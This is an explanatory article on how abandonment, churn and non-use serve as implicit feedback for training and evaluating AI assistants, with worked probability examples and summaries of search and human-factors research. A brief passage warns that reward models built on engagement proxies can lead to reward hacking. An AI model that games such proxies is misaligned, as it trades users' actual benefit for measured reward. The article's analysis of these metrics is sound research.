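# Abandonment, churn and non-use as feedback for training and evaluating AI assistants

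## What are abandonment, churn and non-use, and how does a company record them?

Abandonment means ending a search, session or conversation without taking any further action that the system can record. Churn means leaving the whole product for good. Non-use means that people don't use an available product or feature, whether or not they have tried it before. Companies that offer AI assistants (programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and write text or code on request) record or estimate all three and treat them as evidence of how good the assistant is.

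Abandonment, churn and non-use are forms of implicit feedback, which is evidence about quality that a company infers from what people do. Explicit feedback is what people give when asked, such as a rating or a comment. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the options ChatGPT offered for explicit feedback in May 2023: thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a comment box, and, if the user had asked for a second attempt at an answer, a question about whether it was better, worse or the same.

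### Why companies want implicit feedback

Few users press the rating buttons. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers at Google who sent about 36,000 messages to an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of the exchanges, or 0.6%. The ratings are also coarse. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards a bare accept or reject.

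The few users who give feedback may also differ from everyone else. This would create selection bias, the error that arises when the people or events in the records differ systematically from those missing from them. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, more than three quarters of the 526 respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, though some of that skew may come from recruiting on technical forums and a paid survey site. Asking everyone for feedback more often is a poor solution. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that direct requests can be disruptive, and Chang and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that frequent requests lower satisfaction.

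Behaviour is much easier to collect. The company already keeps logs, so there is no extra cost. Nearly every user leaves some trace, and the traces come from real tasks. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which concerns a small model that learns from its users, adds that politeness does not distort actions: a shopper may thank the assistant but still give up without buying anything. It also warns that behaviour is a biased signal too.

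Search engines and recommendation systems have used clicks as feedback for decades. Chat assistants give people little to click on, so companies track other behavior, such as whether the person takes a suggestion, writes again or comes back.

### Turning silence into an event

A server can log a click when it happens but not the absence of one, so the company has to decide how long a user must go without acting before it counts as abandonment, churn or non-use. That period ranges from under a second to a year.

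The briefest kind of non-use is ignoring a suggestion. A coding assistant suggests the next few words or lines while a programmer types. Microsoft's editor VS Code distinguishes three outcomes for a suggestion that appears on screen: the user explicitly accepts it, explicitly rejects it, or does neither. In the last case, the editor reports the suggestion as ignored, and can also report that a newer suggestion replaced it or that the user typed something different.

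A company may record a suggestion as ignored when the user had no time to read it. Meta's coding assistant, CodeCompose, removes a suggestion at the next keystroke or cursor movement. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) explains that long suggestions could take over two seconds to generate, so some never reached the screen. An earlier paper, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), gives an acceptance rate of 22%, counting only suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds. Such a cut-off can change the rate considerably. Suppose users accept 22 of the 100 suggestions that pass it, and another 50 disappear too quickly for anyone to react. Counting those 50 as ignored would lower the rate to below 15%, even though the tool and its users behaved the same way. Users may also delete or heavily rewrite what they accepted, so *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed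 Code Completion Service* (2024) adopts a stricter "strong acceptance" rate.

Companies usually detect the end of a conversation with an inactivity timeout. After a set gap, the software closes the session and treats the next action as the start of a new one. The conventional gap is 30 minutes. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces this figure to a 1995 study of web browsing that found a mean gap of 9.3 minutes between actions. The researchers in the 1995 study added one and a half standard deviations to the mean and got 25.5 minutes, which others later rounded to 30.

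Whether any timeout is right is disputed. In *What's in a Session*, Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2010) tried a range of timeouts on two months of web traffic from about a thousand students. The number of sessions, their length and the number of requests in each changed steadily with the timeout, without levelling off. A five-minute timeout gave plausible-sounding figures, an average of 520 sessions per student of a little over ten minutes each, but Meiss and colleagues called the choice of timeout "purely arbitrary".

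Halfaker and colleagues disagree. Across several online services, they found that the gaps between a user's actions mostly cluster around a minute and around a day, and they set the threshold where a gap is equally likely to belong to either cluster. They recommend about an hour, though their fitted values ranged from 14 minutes (between online games) to 335 minutes (between questions on the programming site Stack Overflow). The disagreement may come partly from the data, because Meiss and colleagues had every page a student opened anywhere, while Halfaker and colleagues looked at one kind of action on one service at a time. An assistant's log looks more like the data Halfaker and colleagues used, but none of their services was an AI assistant, so an hour is only a starting guess.

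*Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (2022) applied the same method to longer gaps, treating whole visits to an insurance website as parts of one task if they were less than ten days apart.

In customer service, the rule for classifying a customer's silence determines whether a conversation is billed. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its assistant Fin resolves. If the customer goes quiet for 24 hours after an answer, Intercom records an "assumed resolution" and bills for it, even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed over to a person. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the same silence counts as abandonment and isn't billed. Intercom also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the conversation for more help. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*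 sets a wait of 72 hours for standard messaging agents and adds a check by an AI model that the response was relevant. For advanced messaging agents, the default is two hours from the first message. None of these waiting times can establish that a silent customer left because the answer met their need, which is called good abandonment.

### Deciding that someone has gone for good

Churn takes longer to establish. A cancelled subscription gives an unambiguous date, as Guitart, Fernández del Río and Periáñez (2019) point out in *Understanding Player Engagement and In-Game Purchasing Behavior with Ensemble Learning*, but people who use a product for free have no subscription to cancel, and they rarely close their accounts. In *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2018) found that only 1% of an online game's players who had been inactive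 for over a year had deleted their accounts.

Churn usually means a set period without activity, but the length of that period varies widely. *ChurnNet* (2026) lists three, six and twelve months as common choices in retail. *Early Churn Prediction from Large Scale User-Product Interaction Time Series* (2023) used one week for a fantasy-sports platform, and Lee and colleagues used five weeks. A short window wrongly counts people as churned when they were on a trip or had an exam. A longer window leads to fewer mistakes, but by the time it ends, the company has little chance of winning back the people who left.

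Guitart and colleagues made the compromise explicit for a mobile card game by choosing the shortest window for which under 5% of supposed churners came back and those returners accounted for under 1% of sales. Over the same two months, that window was 9 days for the biggest spenders and 13 for all paying players. They needed 50 days to decide that a big spender had stopped buying. *User Engagement in Mobile Health Applications* (Olaniyi, Fernández del Río and colleagues, 2022) reports windows of 19 to 74 days for a training app for birth attendants in India and Ethiopia, depending on the country and the method.

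Some people come back after the window ends, however long it is. Guitart and colleagues distinguish players who had only paused from "resurrected" players, who stayed away for at least 30 days and then returned. Nearly 30% of the players in their sample were resurrected at some point.

Other users' windows have not yet run out when the company takes its count. If a person last appeared four days earlier, it is not yet clear whether they have left. Statisticians call such a record censored, meaning that the company knows only that the user lasted at least a certain number of days. Survival analysis, a family of methods for estimating the time until an event, can use these incomplete records without anyone having to guess whether the user will return.

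Retention measures the same thing in reverse, as the share of users who are active again after a stated time. Day-30 retention counts those active on the thirtieth day after first use. Nam and colleagues used a looser test, at least one request in a later four-week period. Someone who uses the assistant every Monday would pass this test but could easily fail the Day-30 one.

If a person never tries a feature, the log contains no record of that. The company can find non-users only by taking a list of everyone who had access and removing those who used the feature, which doesn't separate people who decided against it from people who never noticed it. Light users are also easy to miss. Nam and colleagues kept only developers who had made more than ten requests, to screen out people who were just trying the tool. Their method relies on the mood of a developer's follow-up messages, so it can't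 assess the third of conversations where the developer wrote once and left.

### Training, choosing and monitoring

A company can use these records to train a model, choose which model to ship, or monitor a product after release.

Training usually goes through a reward model, which learns to predict a feedback signal. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the assistant to make responses with high predicted scores more likely.

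Behaviour can take the raters' place. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this at Chai, a company whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They gave each response a label *y* of 1 or 0 according to what the user did next, for instance whether the user wrote again. The reward model *R* then estimated the probability of a 1 for a response *r*:

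*R*(*r*) = *P*(*y* = 1 | *r*, the conversation so far)

They used this score for best-of-N selection, not to retrain the chatbot. The chatbot drafts N responses (four in the first experiments), the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The standard way to choose between models is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Irvine and colleagues gave one group the plain chatbot and another the chatbot with the reward model, then compared the length of conversations over the next twelve hours or more. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Running both versions at once matters because Chai's mix of users changed with the hour and the season.

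Monitoring does not change the model. Nam and colleagues propose using their mood score mainly to find conversations worth a researcher's time. Developers with lower scores were less likely to return, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

In each case the record is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the company cannot measure directly. Message counts and active days measure engagement, which is how much people use the assistant whether or not it benefits them, rather than usefulness, which is how far it advances what they would, on reflection, want from it. A long conversation can be a good or a bad sign. Chai treats longer conversations as better, but in Google's logs conversations with negative sentiment ran to about ten turns and neutral ones to about four. An analyst who mistakes a bad sign for a good one may notice the error, but if the same error is built into a reward model,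 training will steer the assistant towards whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the assistant raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### One log under four rules

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding assistant three questions within ten minutes on a Monday morning. Between the second and third questions, a suggestion appears in her file for half a second and disappears as she keeps typing. The assistant answers the third question, and she closes her laptop. Nine days later, she returns to the conversation and asks for more help with the same code.

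| Rule | Label on day 8 | Label after her return on day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion counts only after 750 milliseconds on screen | No suggestion to count | No change |
| 24 hours of silence after an answer is a resolution | Third answer resolved the problem | Resolution withdrawn |
| Seven days without activity is churn | User lost | User active again, wrongly marked as lost |
| Visits less than ten days apart belong to one task | Task still open | Same task, continued |

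On day 8, the company's records can therefore label the third answer a success and the user lost, both because of the same silence. A day later, neither label is correct. With a five-week window, the company would never have recorded her as churned. If it had finalized its training data on day 8, the third answer would remain there as a success until someone rebuilt the labels.

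## Does leaving mean that the person was satisfied or that they gave up?

Leaving can mean either, and which is more likely depends on how often the product succeeds and what people use it for. Search engines ran into this problem long before chat assistants. When someone looks at a page of results and closes it without clicking anything, search companies generally read that as a failure, reasoning that a person who had found something useful would have clicked on it.

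That reasoning weakened once results pages began to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers directly. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself answered the query. The three Google researchers sampled abandoned queries from a week of the company's logs in autumn 2008, counting a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. They took 400 phone queries and 400 PC queries from each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China.

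The logs did not record what users wanted, so Li and colleagues read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. They counted "1 USD in GBP" but not "free ringtones", because the person presumably wanted the download itself. They also counted ambiguous queries if at least one strong interpretation qualified.

| Country | Abandoned phone queries that a results page could answer | Abandoned PC queries that a results page could answer |
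|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds because they describe what a perfect page could have done. When Li and colleagues checked the pages Google actually returned, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on PCs. They suggest that phone users asked simpler questions and avoided opening web pages, which was slow and clumsy on the phones of the time. In the United States, 43% of the answerable phone queries were for a local address or phone number.

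Judging by the query alone can also miss successes. One of the three researchers, watching a basketball game, searched for "iupui" on his phone only to find out which university the letters stood for, and he read the name on the results page. Under the researchers' own coding rules, this was a search for a website, so leaving without a click would have looked like a failure.

### Asking people why they left

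Chuklin and Serdyukov, in *Good Abandonments in Factoid Queries*, objected that an outsider's label of "good abandonment" does not establish that the user was satisfied. Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked searchers why they abandoned searches, both in a retrospective survey and at the moment they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but about one in five abandonments were unrelated to satisfaction. Someone whose train arrives in the middle of a search leaves the same record as someone who has found the answer, so a company that classifies every departure as a success or a failure will mislabel some of them.

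A company can't ask everyone who leaves why they left, so researchers have tried to infer the reason from what people did beforehand. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, asked 60 people to complete five short tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score, and to rate their satisfaction after each. They trained a classifier on 461 queries that received no clicks. Unlike Li and colleagues, they counted a query as abandoned even if the person went on to search again.

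The classifier used two groups of features. One described the query and the session, including the query's length and whether the person rephrased it. The other described how often and how fast the person swiped, and how long each answer stayed on screen. Williams and colleagues estimated reading time by multiplying the time spent on each view of the page by the share of the screen that the answer filled, then adding up the results. An answer that filled half the screen for six seconds and a tenth of it for another ten seconds would get an estimated reading time of 3 + 1 = 4 seconds.

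Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. More swiping went with slightly less satisfaction, and more reading time per pixel of an answer went with slightly more, but these correlations were only about 0.1 in size. The best classifier was right for 75% of the abandoned queries, compared with 73% without the movement and reading features and 68% from labelling every abandonment as dissatisfied. When it labelled an abandonment as satisfied, it was right 59% of the time.

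Even that performance may overstate how well the method works. Participants rated whole tasks, so Williams and colleagues had to assign the ratings to individual queries. For a satisfying task, they labelled the last query satisfied and every earlier one dissatisfied. Rephrasing a query was the strongest sign of dissatisfaction (a correlation of −0.35), but the labelling rule partly guarantees this, since it never labels a query satisfied if the person followed it with another one. On a larger set of real queries, which paid judges labelled from screenshots, accuracy fell to 68%.

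### From classifier to company metric

Microsoft applied this work in its search engine, Bing, where success metrics help decide which changes reach users. Machmouchi recounts in *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* that Bing at first treated the presence of certain elements on the page as a sign of success. Williams and colleagues warn that if a weather box counts as evidence of satisfaction, a system that learns to maximize the metric may show weather boxes to everyone. They therefore left such features out of their main classifier, although including them would have raised its accuracy from 75% to 78%.

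Bing later switched to measuring what people do across a session. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) extended an existing success metric with data on which parts of the page were visible, then tested it in an A/B experiment on traffic from millions of users. Accounting for good abandonment significantly affected the metric's performance.

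*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Microsoft metric. Trained judges watched video recordings of complete search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of 1,895 abandoned queries successful and 6.5% of clicked queries unsuccessful. The researchers deliberately included extra mobile and multi-query sessions, which are harder to interpret, so 53.2% is not an estimate for all Microsoft search traffic.

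A model then learned to predict the judges' decisions without the video. Signs of a good abandonment included spending time on the results page, not scrolling straight down it, and not rewording the query in a way that suggested the user was struggling. On abandoned queries, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68. Guessing would give 0.50, and an earlier rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45.

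The metric has changed decisions. In one experiment, a new ranking model clearly increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment. The combined metric did not change significantly, so the team kept working on the model instead of shipping it.

To validate the metric, Hwang and colleagues compared it with the number of sessions per user in 12 experiments. The two moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and in the other four the metric showed no significant change. But sessions per user measures engagement, and a search engine that answers a question fully the first time may get fewer visits, so this agreement is weak evidence that the metric captures usefulness.

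### When AI writes the answer

Google now puts an AI-generated summary above many of its search results, which should make good abandonment more common. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

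Pew Research Center did not measure whether the summaries satisfied people. It counted a session as ended when a person left the browser for at least five seconds. The searches that produced summaries also differed from those that didn't. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and for only 8% of searches with one or two words. A person who asks a factual question may be more likely to stop after one page whether or not a summary appears. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the ten-point gap the summaries caused, or how many of the people who left had what they needed.

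Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected satisfaction ratings through a short questionnaire shown under a commercial search engine's AI summaries. They matched the ratings for 6,589 queries with what the same users did on the page, and found that familiar signals were ambiguous. In ordinary search, opening a result and reading it for more than 30 seconds suggests satisfaction, but after an AI summary it may mean that the summary left something out or made the person curious to learn more.

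A simple rule based on clicks and rephrased queries had a correlation of only 0.18 with users' ratings, and a rule based on reading time reached 0.29. A language model that saw the question and the summary but not the user's behaviour reached 0.35. Wang and colleagues got the best result, 0.46, by training a model to interpret each action using the question, the summary and any page the person had opened. Behaviour adds information when a model reads it in context, but a correlation of 0.46 still leaves about four fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained.

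### How chatbot conversations end

Every chatbot conversation ends eventually, so the fact that someone left isn't enough to tell whether they were satisfied or gave up. The point at which they left and what they wrote before that may be informative.

People who continue a conversation often give feedback on the previous answer. Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages in about a hundred conversations. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, 30 of the second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative, counting messages that rephrased a request, corrected a mistake or asked for something the answer had left out. Praise was rare, and some of it was misplaced, since users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests.

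If dissatisfied people often write back and satisfied people seldom say so, silence after an answer should be some evidence of success. But these labels, like the mood score that Nam and colleagues used at Google, miss anyone who gave up without writing again, so they can't show how common giving up silently is.

If a user sends a closing message, it helps show whether they were satisfied or gave up. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, notes that users often say thanks at the end of a successful exchange, and that expressing frustration was among the strongest signs that a user would not continue.

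*From Retrieval to Synthesis* lists "thats still wrong" and "ur wrong" among its examples of frustration. A user who leaves after a message like that has probably given up, but many people leave without thanking the assistant or complaining.

Reading the whole conversation does not reliably show whether the person was satisfied or gave up, either. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), two people read a sample of chatbot conversations and judged whether the user's main task was complete by the end. They agreed on 62% of the sample, for a kappa of 0.25 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model given the same task agreed with one of them about as well as they agreed with each other, and with the other even less.

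Often the outcome happens outside the chat. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines 67 episodes in which people asked an assistant for advice on buying something. In 49 of them the user wrote nothing further on the subject, and the other 18 did not show whether the person bought anything. One user rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away, but may still have booked somewhere else.

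*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that models predicted satisfaction with a whole session better when they accounted for whether the user continued or stopped after each answer. But more departures don't necessarily mean a worse assistant. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) had simulated users talk to seven assistants and found almost no correlation (0.106) between how often an assistant resolved the task and how often users abandoned it. Claude Opus 4.8 had both the most satisfied exits (152) and the most abandonments (47), which a plain count of exits would have combined. Seven assistants are too few for a firm estimate, and simulated users may not leave for the same reasons as real people.

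Some developers still treat leaving as a sign of failure. *TRACE* (2026), a system for finding faults in AI agents, lists an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction and gives it the same weight as a thumbs-down. That depends on telling an abrupt ending from an ordinary one, and a person who has just received the figure they needed may also leave abruptly.

### What share of departures are successes?

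An example with invented numbers shows how badly such a rule can fail. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, and 70 of them solve the user's problem. Users leave after 90% of the answers that solve their problem and 40% of those that don't. After the rest, they write again.

| | User leaves | User writes again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Problem not solved | 12 | 18 | 30 |
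| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 75 departures, 63 are successes, or 84%. In general, if *s* is the share of answers that solve the problem, *a* the chance of leaving after a solved answer and *b* the chance of leaving after an unsolved one, then:

*P*(solved | left) = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

A company that labelled every departure a failure would mislabel 63 of the 75. If it also trained a reward model to favour answers that get a reply, it would penalize nine tenths of the answers that worked.

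Reversing the rule and labelling every departure a success would be right 84% of the time, but it would also count 12 of the 30 unsolved answers as successes because those users gave up quietly. A departure is also not very strong evidence. The company could already expect 70% of answers to succeed, and learning that the user left raises that only to 84%. If the assistant were much weaker and fewer than about 31% of its answers solved the problem, most departures would be failures even though users behaved the same way.

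The total number of departures is also a poor measure of improvement. Suppose departures rise from 75 to 81 per 100 answers after the company releases a new version of the assistant. The new version might be solving 82% of problems instead of 70%. Or it might be solving the same 70%, but people with unsolved problems lose patience sooner and leave 60% of the time instead of 40%. Both produce 81 departures, so the company would need other evidence, such as a survey of people who left, to tell them apart.

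### Products for company or entertainment

In the example, people leave more often after a good answer because it solves the problem they came with. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company, or to play out a story, has no such stopping point. Hicke and Tomlinson found something similar when they checked conversations that a language model had marked as incomplete. Many contained no concrete task, and in some the user had said only "Hi".

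Suppose that people using a companion chatbot still enjoy 70 of 100 replies and still leave after 40% of those they don't enjoy, but leave after only 10% of those they do. They then leave 7 times after replies they enjoyed and 12 times after replies they didn't. The share of departures that follow an enjoyable reply drops from 84% to 37%, so a company that treats leaving as a bad sign is right more often than not.

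Even here, the result could easily change, because people also leave when the phone rings or it is time to sleep. If such interruptions end one in nine of the conversations that would otherwise have continued, there are 14 departures after enjoyable replies and 14 after the others. An enjoyable reply is also not necessarily useful, since a person may enjoy a conversation and later wish they had ended it an hour earlier.

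Some people say goodbye before they leave, which is good evidence that they meant to leave and were not interrupted. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of those with an app called Flourish and 11.8% of those in a dataset from research on loneliness. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and passed 50% among the most engaged users. But people say goodbye after dull conversations as well as enjoyable ones, so a farewell doesn't show whether they were satisfied.

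## What can be inferred about a person's values from their not using a tool?

If someone has a tool available and doesn't use it, the simplest explanation is that they don't want it. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a "revealed preference". The inference assumes that the person knew about the tool and judged it correctly, but a log of non-use contains no evidence of either. A formal model of the choice shows how much weaker the inference becomes when those assumptions fail.

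### A user who usually picks the better option

The usual starting point is a "noisily rational" person, who tends to choose the better option but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The probability that this person uses the tool is:

*P*(use) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*U*(use) − *U*(not))))

*U*(use) is what the person gets from using the tool, such as time saved, minus the effort of learning it and checking its output. *U*(not) is what they get otherwise, whether they do the task by hand, use another tool or leave it undone. *b* is how strongly the difference between the two affects the person's choice. If *b* is zero, they are equally likely to use the tool or not, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the higher *U*.

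Not using a valuable tool can be sensible in the short run, because trying it takes effort. Suppose an assistant would save a lawyer 20 minutes on every contract but takes 25 minutes to set up. She would lose five minutes on the next contract but gain almost three hours over ten. If she decides one contract at a time, she may never set it up.

Habit can lower *U*(use), because changing a routine takes effort. But someone who opens the old program without thinking of the new one hasn't compared the two, so the formula doesn't describe them.

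People also act on the value they expect, which may differ from the value they would get. If a user believes an assistant is right 60% of the time when it is actually right 95% of the time, their non-use reflects that belief.

Even when the formula applies, *b* and the utilities appear only as a product. For a person who uses a tool 80% of the time, that product is about 1.39. The same record of use could come from someone who gains a lot from the tool and chooses carelessly, or from someone who gains a little and chooses carefully.

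### People who never noticed the tool

Suppose a company thinks a tool is equally likely to be valuable or not valuable to a given person. People who notice the tool use it with probability 0.8 if it is valuable to them and 0.2 if it isn't. If everyone notices it, non-use raises the probability that it isn't valuable to that person from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose that only 40% of people notice it. Of 100 people who would find it valuable, 40 notice and 32 use it, leaving 68 non-users. Of 100 people who wouldn't, 40 notice and 8 use it, leaving 92. The tool is therefore not valuable to 92 of the 160 non-users, or 57.5%. In general, if *n* is the share of people who notice:

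*P*(not valuable | not used) = (1 − 0.2*n*) / ((1 − 0.2*n*) + (1 − 0.8*n*))

| Share who notice the tool | Chance it is not valuable to a non-user | Chance it is valuable to a user |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 57.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 51.6% | 80% |

Use remains equally strong evidence in every row, because anyone who used the tool must have noticed it. An explicit rejection, such as a programmer dismissing a code suggestion, has the same advantage. Non-use is almost no evidence of what people value when few of them notice the tool, so a company that removed its least-used features would tend to remove the ones that were hardest to find.

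The company could estimate *n* with an experiment. If it pointed out the tool to a random half of its users, 50% of that half would use it, compared with 20% of the others, so *n* would be 20/50, or 40%. This works only if everyone reads the notice and the notice doesn't persuade anyone.

### What were the options?

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general scheme that includes the formula above as a special case. They want robots to learn a reward function, a score for how good each course of events is for a person, from whatever that person does. The designer first specifies the set of options the person was choosing from. The designer then specifies what would happen under each option, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding. The probability that the person picks option *c* is:

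*P*(*c*) = exp(*βr*(*c*)) / (the sum of exp(*βr*(*c*′)) over every option *c*′)

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of what would follow from *c*, and *β* has the same role as *b*. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, giving more weight to reward functions that make the observed choice likely.

When a person switches a robot off, it stays where it is, whereas it would have carried on if the person had done nothing. The robot can infer that the person probably preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. The same reasoning applies to non-use of an assistant if the two options are doing the task with the assistant and doing it without.

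Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong. If a person never noticed the assistant, not using it was their only option. The formula then gives non-use a probability of 1 whatever the person values, so non-use carries no information about their values. Designers can also leave options out. For example, a designer may assume that a person chose between the assistant and working alone, when in fact the person ignored the assistant because a colleague had already answered the question.

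The scheme can also treat the kind of feedback a person gives as a choice. Someone who switches the robot off has chosen to do that rather than correct it. Similarly, a user who leaves a chat without replying has chosen not to rephrase the question, which suggests that another attempt didn't seem worth the effort, whether or not the answer was good.

Jeon and colleagues combine several observations by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the observations are independent once the reward is known. Repeated non-use can break this assumption. In the earlier example, 40% of people notice the tool. If a person doesn't use it on ten occasions and has a separate 40% chance of noticing it each time, the probability that the tool isn't valuable to them rises to 95%. If instead 40% of people notice it at the start and the rest never do, the probability after ten occasions is only 52%,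 lower than after a single occasion.

Even people with little need for the tool would probably have tried it at some point if they knew about it. Their chance of using it at least once in ten occasions would be 89%. Ten occasions without any use therefore mostly indicate that the person never noticed the tool. A company that counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would be confident for no good reason.

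### Disuse and distrust

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, neglecting or underusing automation that could help is called disuse. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished disuse from use, misuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, and misuse is relying on it too much. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without enough regard for the people who will work with the result, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but individuals differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley consider use hard to predict.

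"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) identifies false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. Suppose a coding assistant checks 100,000 changes to a program, of which 100 contain a security flaw. It catches 95 of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the sound changes, producing 1,998 false warnings. Fewer than one warning in twenty is then real, so a programmer who stops reading them may still care a great deal about security.

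*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) traces disuse to three kinds of error. People may not recognize that they have a choice, they may misjudge what each option is worth, or they may knowingly choose the worse one. In the formal model, failing to recognize the choice changes the set of options, and misjudging the options changes the expected utilities. Knowingly choosing the worse option is harder to model, because random noise can explain occasional cases, but a person who does it regularly is not noisily rational.

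Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how past students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true results, another saw the model's predictions and the results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the truth.

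A follow-up study with 206 people varied the payment rule and showed everyone both sets of predictions. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet in each of the four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller online study.

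Some loss of confidence was justified. In the larger online study, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. People who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was more accurate. But participants judged people more leniently than the model. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

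Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who had seen the forecasting model perform mostly bet on the human instead. Random mistakes can't explain this. In the noisily rational model, noise can lower the chance of choosing the better option towards 50% but never below it. The participants must have misjudged the options or wanted something besides the bonus, such as the satisfaction of relying on their own work. That satisfaction can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when the alternative was a stranger's predictions.

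A company can't correct for distrust of algorithms by assuming that everyone distrusts them equally. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and describes earlier findings as mixed. For example, people had preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. Use also depends on how much control people have: *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A person may therefore use one version of a tool and refuse another without any change in their values.

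Distrust can weaken the evidence from non-use as much as inattention does. Suppose everyone in the worked example notices the tool, but one visible error cuts use from 80% to 30% among people it would help and from 20% to 10% among everyone else. Non-use then raises the probability that the tool wouldn't help a given person only from 50% to 56%.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

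With those numbers, 20% of people use the tool. The same share would use it if nobody distrusted it but only 40% noticed it, or if everyone noticed it and nobody distrusted it but it was valuable to no one. The company should repair the tool's reputation in the first case, advertise it in the second and withdraw it in the third.

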